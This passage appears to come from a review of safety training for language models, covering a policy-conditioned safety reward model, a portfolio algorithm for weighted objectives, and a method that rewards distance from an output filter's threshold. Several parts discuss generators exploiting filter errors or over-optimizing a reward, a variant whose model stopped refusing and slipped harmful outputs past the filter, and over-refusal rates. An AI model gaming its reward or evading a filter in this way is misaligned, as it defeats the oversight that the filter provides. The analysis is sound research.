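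The accuracy measure is F1, which is high only if the model finds most unsafe responses and most of its flags are correct. On CoSApien, a benchmark with policies for five imaginary deployers, CSRM scored 0.946, compared with 0.869 for the best competing classifier. On DynaBench, which has long custom policies, CSRM scored 0.758, compared with 0.734 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model it started from.

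The gain on CoSApien came from adding and removing categories during training, without which the score was 0.815. The researchers credit the strictness pairs with most of the improvement in calibration, but their results support this on only one of three datasets. On the other two, adding and removing categories reduced calibration error more than the strictness pairs did.

Jiang and colleagues tested over-refusal indirectly, using prompts from XSTest and OR-Bench, which contain harmless requests that sound dangerous. They had each model classify the response "Sure." followed by the request. CSRM had the highest F1 on both, with 0.941 on XSTest and 0.831 on OR-Bench, compared with 0.918 and 0.784 for the best of the other models. A reward model that recognizes harmless compliance should cause fewer over-refusals, but the test doesn't measure how often a generator trained on CSRM refuses.

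In another experiment, CSRM flagged 84% of responses that violated a single category when the policy included that category. Deleting the category lowered the rate by only 12.5 percentage points, while replacing it with an explicit permission lowered it by 71 points. CSRM still applies the general standard of harm it learned in training, so a deployer who wants to allow something has to say so in the policy.

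When a policy both forbids and allows the same content, CSRM usually allows it. The team tested 599 responses under a policy that forbade the content, one that allowed it, and one that contained both clauses. Overall, CSRM flagged 91% of the responses under the first policy, 2% under the second and 27% under the third. The rate under the contradictory policy varied widely by category. It was 9% for privacy violations and 83% for financial crime, for example, so a careless edit that introduces a contradiction could remove most of the protection against one harm but little against another.

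### Training generators for five deployers

To test CSRM as a training signal, the researchers trained Mistral-7B, a small language model with little safety training, separately for each CoSApien deployer. The reward was the safety score times a helpfulness score, as in OpenAI's method. The table compares the results of online reinforcement learning with two safety judges: CSRM and Llama, the unmodified model CSRM was trained from. Higher values are better.

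| Deployer | Safety, Llama | Safety, CSRM | Helpfulness, Llama | Helpfulness, CSRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arab book publisher | 0.916 | 0.766 | 3.80 | 4.75 |
| Film production | 0.866 | 0.810 | 3.49 | 4.93 |
| Game development | 0.869 | 0.797 | 3.59 | 4.72 |
| Language learning | 0.931 | 0.825 | 3.04 | 4.71 |
| Public prosecutor | 0.941 | 0.850 | 4.12 | 4.89 |

CSRM made the generator more helpful and less safe for every deployer. Jiang and colleagues emphasize a combined score that multiplies safety by helpfulness, and CSRM scored highest in all five cases. But that score has the same form as the training reward, and for the book publisher, a 25% gain in helpfulness more than offsets a 16% loss of safety, a tradeoff that a publisher with a strict policy might well reject.

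CSRM did better with an offline method, in which the generator learned from a fixed set of its own responses. Safety was at most 0.005 below Llama's for any deployer and sometimes higher, and helpfulness was higher for four of the five. Online training gives a generator more chances to find responses that the reward model scores too highly. This could explain the lower safety with online training, but the researchers didn't study reward hacking. The evidence that CSRM can score responses against a new policy is therefore stronger than the evidence that it can train a generator to follow a strict one.

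### A few models for many weightings

Deployers may also share definitions but want different weights. Training a model for every weighting is impossible, but a model trained for one weighting is often nearly as good for similar ones. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2026) presents PALM, an algorithm that uses this to build a small portfolio of models, aiming to include at least one good model for every weighting.

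"Good" here refers to the weighted total, minus any KL penalty. For every set of weights, the best model in the portfolio must satisfy

total ≥ (1 − ε) × best possible total − δ

where the developer controls ε and δ. In practice, the best possible total means the best that the chosen training method can reach.

PALM starts with a grid of weightings, spaced more finely where one weight is small, and trains a new model only at weightings where the existing models might fall short. It can often tell without training that they don't, because the best possible weighted total at an average of two weightings is never higher than the same average of their best totals. Suppose model A, trained on helpfulness alone, scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, and model B, trained on safety alone, scores 0.4 and 0.8. If 0.9 and 0.8 are the best possible scores for helpfulness and safety, no model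 can total more than 0.85 at equal weights. A and B each total 0.6, so a new model might still do better.

| Weights | Total, model A | Total, model B | Upper limit for any model | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.89 | A is within 6%, so no training |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.85 | Train a third model |

At the end, PALM removes any models it can do without.

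For d criteria and two tolerances μ and α, the theorem guarantees that ε is at most 2μ and that the portfolio contains at most

d × [2 + (6/μ) ln(1/α)]^(d−1)

models. The other allowance, δ, is at most 3dα times the largest possible total reward, plus 2μ times the largest penalty. With two criteria, μ = 0.05 and α = 0.01, the limit is about 1,100 models, and with seven criteria it is about 2 × 10¹⁷. These are worst cases, and the portfolios in the experiments were tiny. The table gives the largest percentage by which the best model in the portfolio fell short of one chosen for the exact weighting, over a set of random test weightings.

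| Criteria | Models | PALM | Evenly spaced weightings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, harmlessness | 1 | 44% | 61% |
| | 2 | 5.4% | 5.3% |
| | 4 | 0.04% | 1.0% |
| Helpfulness, harmlessness, humor | 3 | 3.5% | 5.0% |
| | 6 | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Four measures, including safety and coherence | 2 | 18% | 49% |
| | 5 | 6.8% | 15% |

For helpfulness and harmlessness, a single model performed very badly on some weightings, while two models performed fairly well across the range. PALM also had the advantage of trying more models than it kept, for example eight to find the portfolio of four. When Kim and colleagues ran the same search on an evenly spaced grid, the portfolio of four did equally well, so on this task the search mattered more than the choice of grid. With four measures, PALM trained only 11 or 12 models from a grid of 14,911 weightings to find the portfolio of five.

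Evenly spaced weights can also produce near-duplicate answers. When asked "Is it wrong to kill rabbits for fun?", the model with equal weights and the model with all its weight on the second reward, apparently harmlessness, gave almost the same reply, that it isn't wrong. The model with weights of 0.70 and 0.30 replied that people generally consider it wrong. The example also suggests that a high weight on a harmlessness score doesn't guarantee an answer most people would call harmless.

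The guarantee covers only the weighted total. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and violence has a weight of 0.05, a model can score 0.4 lower on violence than the model with the best total and still come within 0.02 of that total. A portfolio therefore suits a developer who wants to minimize total harm, with or without weighting by severity. A developer with a limit for each category could use the portfolio as a list of candidates and check each candidate's rate of each harm directly.

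### When a filter checks the output

If a safety classifier also blocks finished outputs that score above a threshold, the safety requirement applies to the generator and the filter together. Ball and Haupt (2026), in *Don't Walk the Line*, argue that training the generator merely to get past the filter encourages outputs close to the threshold, where the filter makes the most mistakes. Their method, Boundary Guidance, rewards distance from the threshold in either direction:

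reward = u + |t − 0.5|

where u is a helpfulness score, t is the filter's probability that the output is unsafe, and 0.5 is the threshold. An output at 0.05 or 0.95 earns a bonus of 0.45, while one at 0.50 earns nothing. The generator can therefore gain from being clearly unsafe, since the filter will then block it reliably.

The theorem assumes that as an output's harm score rises, the value of showing it never rises and the value of blocking it never falls, and that the two values are equal at the threshold. The value of the whole system is then lowest at the threshold and never falls as the score moves away from it.

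The bonus is the same in both directions from the threshold, but moving toward safe outputs is better. Suppose showing a safe output is worth 1, showing a harmful one is worth −1 and blocking is worth 0. If the filter's estimated probability of harm, t, is calibrated, showing an output is worth 1 − 2t on average. At t = 0.1 the filter shows the output, which is worth 0.8. At t = 0.9 it blocks the output, which is worth 0, the same as at the threshold. The bonus is 0.4 in both cases. Equal bonuses would be right if blocking a harmful output were as valuable as showing a safe one, but then a system would earn credit for producing harmful text and catching it. In practice, the helpfulness score has to steer the generator toward safe outputs.

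Ball and Haupt trained four models on 7,880 prompts. About half were jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training), and most of the rest were ordinary instructions. Llama Guard 2 filtered the outputs, and GPT-4.1 rated the results from 1 to 4 for helpfulness and from 0 to 3 for harm. Blocked outputs got the lowest rating for helpfulness and the best for harm.

| Model | Harm before | Harm after | Change in helpfulness | Confident filter scores on jailbreaks |
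|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.27 | 0.17 | +0.13 | 80% → 97% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.19 | 0.04 | +0.03 | 87% → 97% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.07 | 0.04 | +0.03 | 93% → 97% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.14 | 0.03 | −0.05 | 92% → 100% |

"Confident" means a score below 0.1 or above 0.9. Harm fell for every model, and the only loss of helpfulness was too small to be statistically significant. However, the comparison is with the models before this training, so it doesn't show whether rewarding distance from the threshold works better than rewarding a low harm score. The generators also wrote at most 96 tokens per response during training, so the results may not apply to long answers.

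The generator may learn to exploit the filter's errors, as in other cases of over-optimization, by writing harmful texts that the filter confidently mistakes for safe ones. The method depends on the filter being more accurate far from its threshold, which Ball and Haupt acknowledge as a limitation. The lower harm ratings are some evidence against such exploitation, because they come from a different model. For more direct evidence, people could label the outputs that score below 0.1 before and after training. If the share of harmful ones rose, the generator would be exploiting the filter.

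Encouraging clearly unsafe outputs did cause harm in one variant, which left out the helpfulness score and rewarded higher harm scores whenever the filter had classified the prompt as unsafe. The number of blocked responses from the 14-billion-parameter model rose from 33 to 305, its harm rating rose by 0.13, and its helpfulness rating fell by 0.25. The model had stopped refusing, and the filter didn't catch all of its harmful responses.

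With several classifiers, the system would block an output if any score exceeded its threshold. Ball and Haupt note that the expected value then depends on how the classifiers' scores are correlated. Averaging the bonuses would be a mistake because it can reward adding harmful content to an output that is already certain to be blocked. For example, an output scoring 0.9 for violence and 0.5 for sexual content has an average bonus of 0.2, and adding explicit sexual content would raise it to 0.4. Measuring only the distance between the highest score and the threshold avoids this problem, as long as all the classifiers use the same threshold.

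### Who sets the weights

In the studies so far, the weights came mostly from the developers and their models. Mu and colleagues fitted their weights to a ranking they wrote, and a language model ranked the severity of harms for CSRM. Users of Meta's chatbot influenced training through their heart reactions, but the developers decided how much those counted. Bao and colleagues argue that organizations with concentrated computing power, data and authority have disproportionate influence on which preferences models learn, but they don't measure whose preferences prevailed.

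A detailed written policy can still omit numbers that a training objective needs. CoSApien's game-development policy distinguishes dead bodies from severed limbs, and insults about nationality from insults about race, but it doesn't give a tolerable rate for any of them or state whether a severed limb is worse than a racist insult. Someone has to make these choices before training, and using a formula with equal weights makes them by default.

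People don't fully agree even on simpler questions. The crowdworkers for Safe RLHF agreed on which response was safer 66.5% of the time. The two researchers who checked CSRM's guideline pairs had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.7 on which text was stricter. Neither figure shows whether the raters disagreed because they held different values, lacked information or misread the text, and the remedy depends on the cause.

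People can disagree about which generator is better even when its error rates have been measured, because they weigh the errors differently. For example, two generators might each answer 2,000 test prompts. The cautious one gives self-harm instructions in 0.2% of its answers and wrongly refuses 12% of harmless requests in a separate test. The other has rates of 0.5% and 4%. If both kinds of request are equally common in use, the cautious generator wrongly refuses about 27 more requests for each harmful answer it avoids (8 points divided by 0.3 points). It is better for anyone who thinks one harmful answer is worse than that many wrongful refusals.

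Someone who puts the ratio at 5 and someone who puts it at 200 disagree over values, and more testing won't settle their choice. Two people at 100 and 200 also disagree, but both would choose the cautious generator, so they don't have to agree on a weight. With only 4 and 10 harmful answers observed, the difference of 0.3 points has a standard error of about 0.19. Moving the difference by one standard error in either direction puts the break-even ratio anywhere from 16 to 71. Someone who is sure their ratio is 50 therefore can't choose until someone tests more outputs.

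Bao and colleagues similarly distinguish cases where the people affected hold different values from cases where the model lacks information it needs. For missing information, they recommend asking, abstaining or referring the matter to someone else. For lasting disagreement, they suggest presenting several positions, adapting to a legitimate context or letting those affected take part in the decision. In a pilot with 91 invented prompts and four models, only 13.7% of responses fully met their criteria for handling such cases. In one type of failure, the model gave a cautious-looking answer about security but never asked whether the user had authorization.

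They also criticize dropping examples on which raters disagree, because this removes the cases that reveal a conflict of values. Hounie and colleagues, for example, keep only unanimous labels. A developer could instead give the raters the missing context and ask them again. If they then agree, the original labels lacked information. If they still disagree, whoever is responsible for the policy needs to decide the question, and averaging the labels would settle it without anyone noticing.
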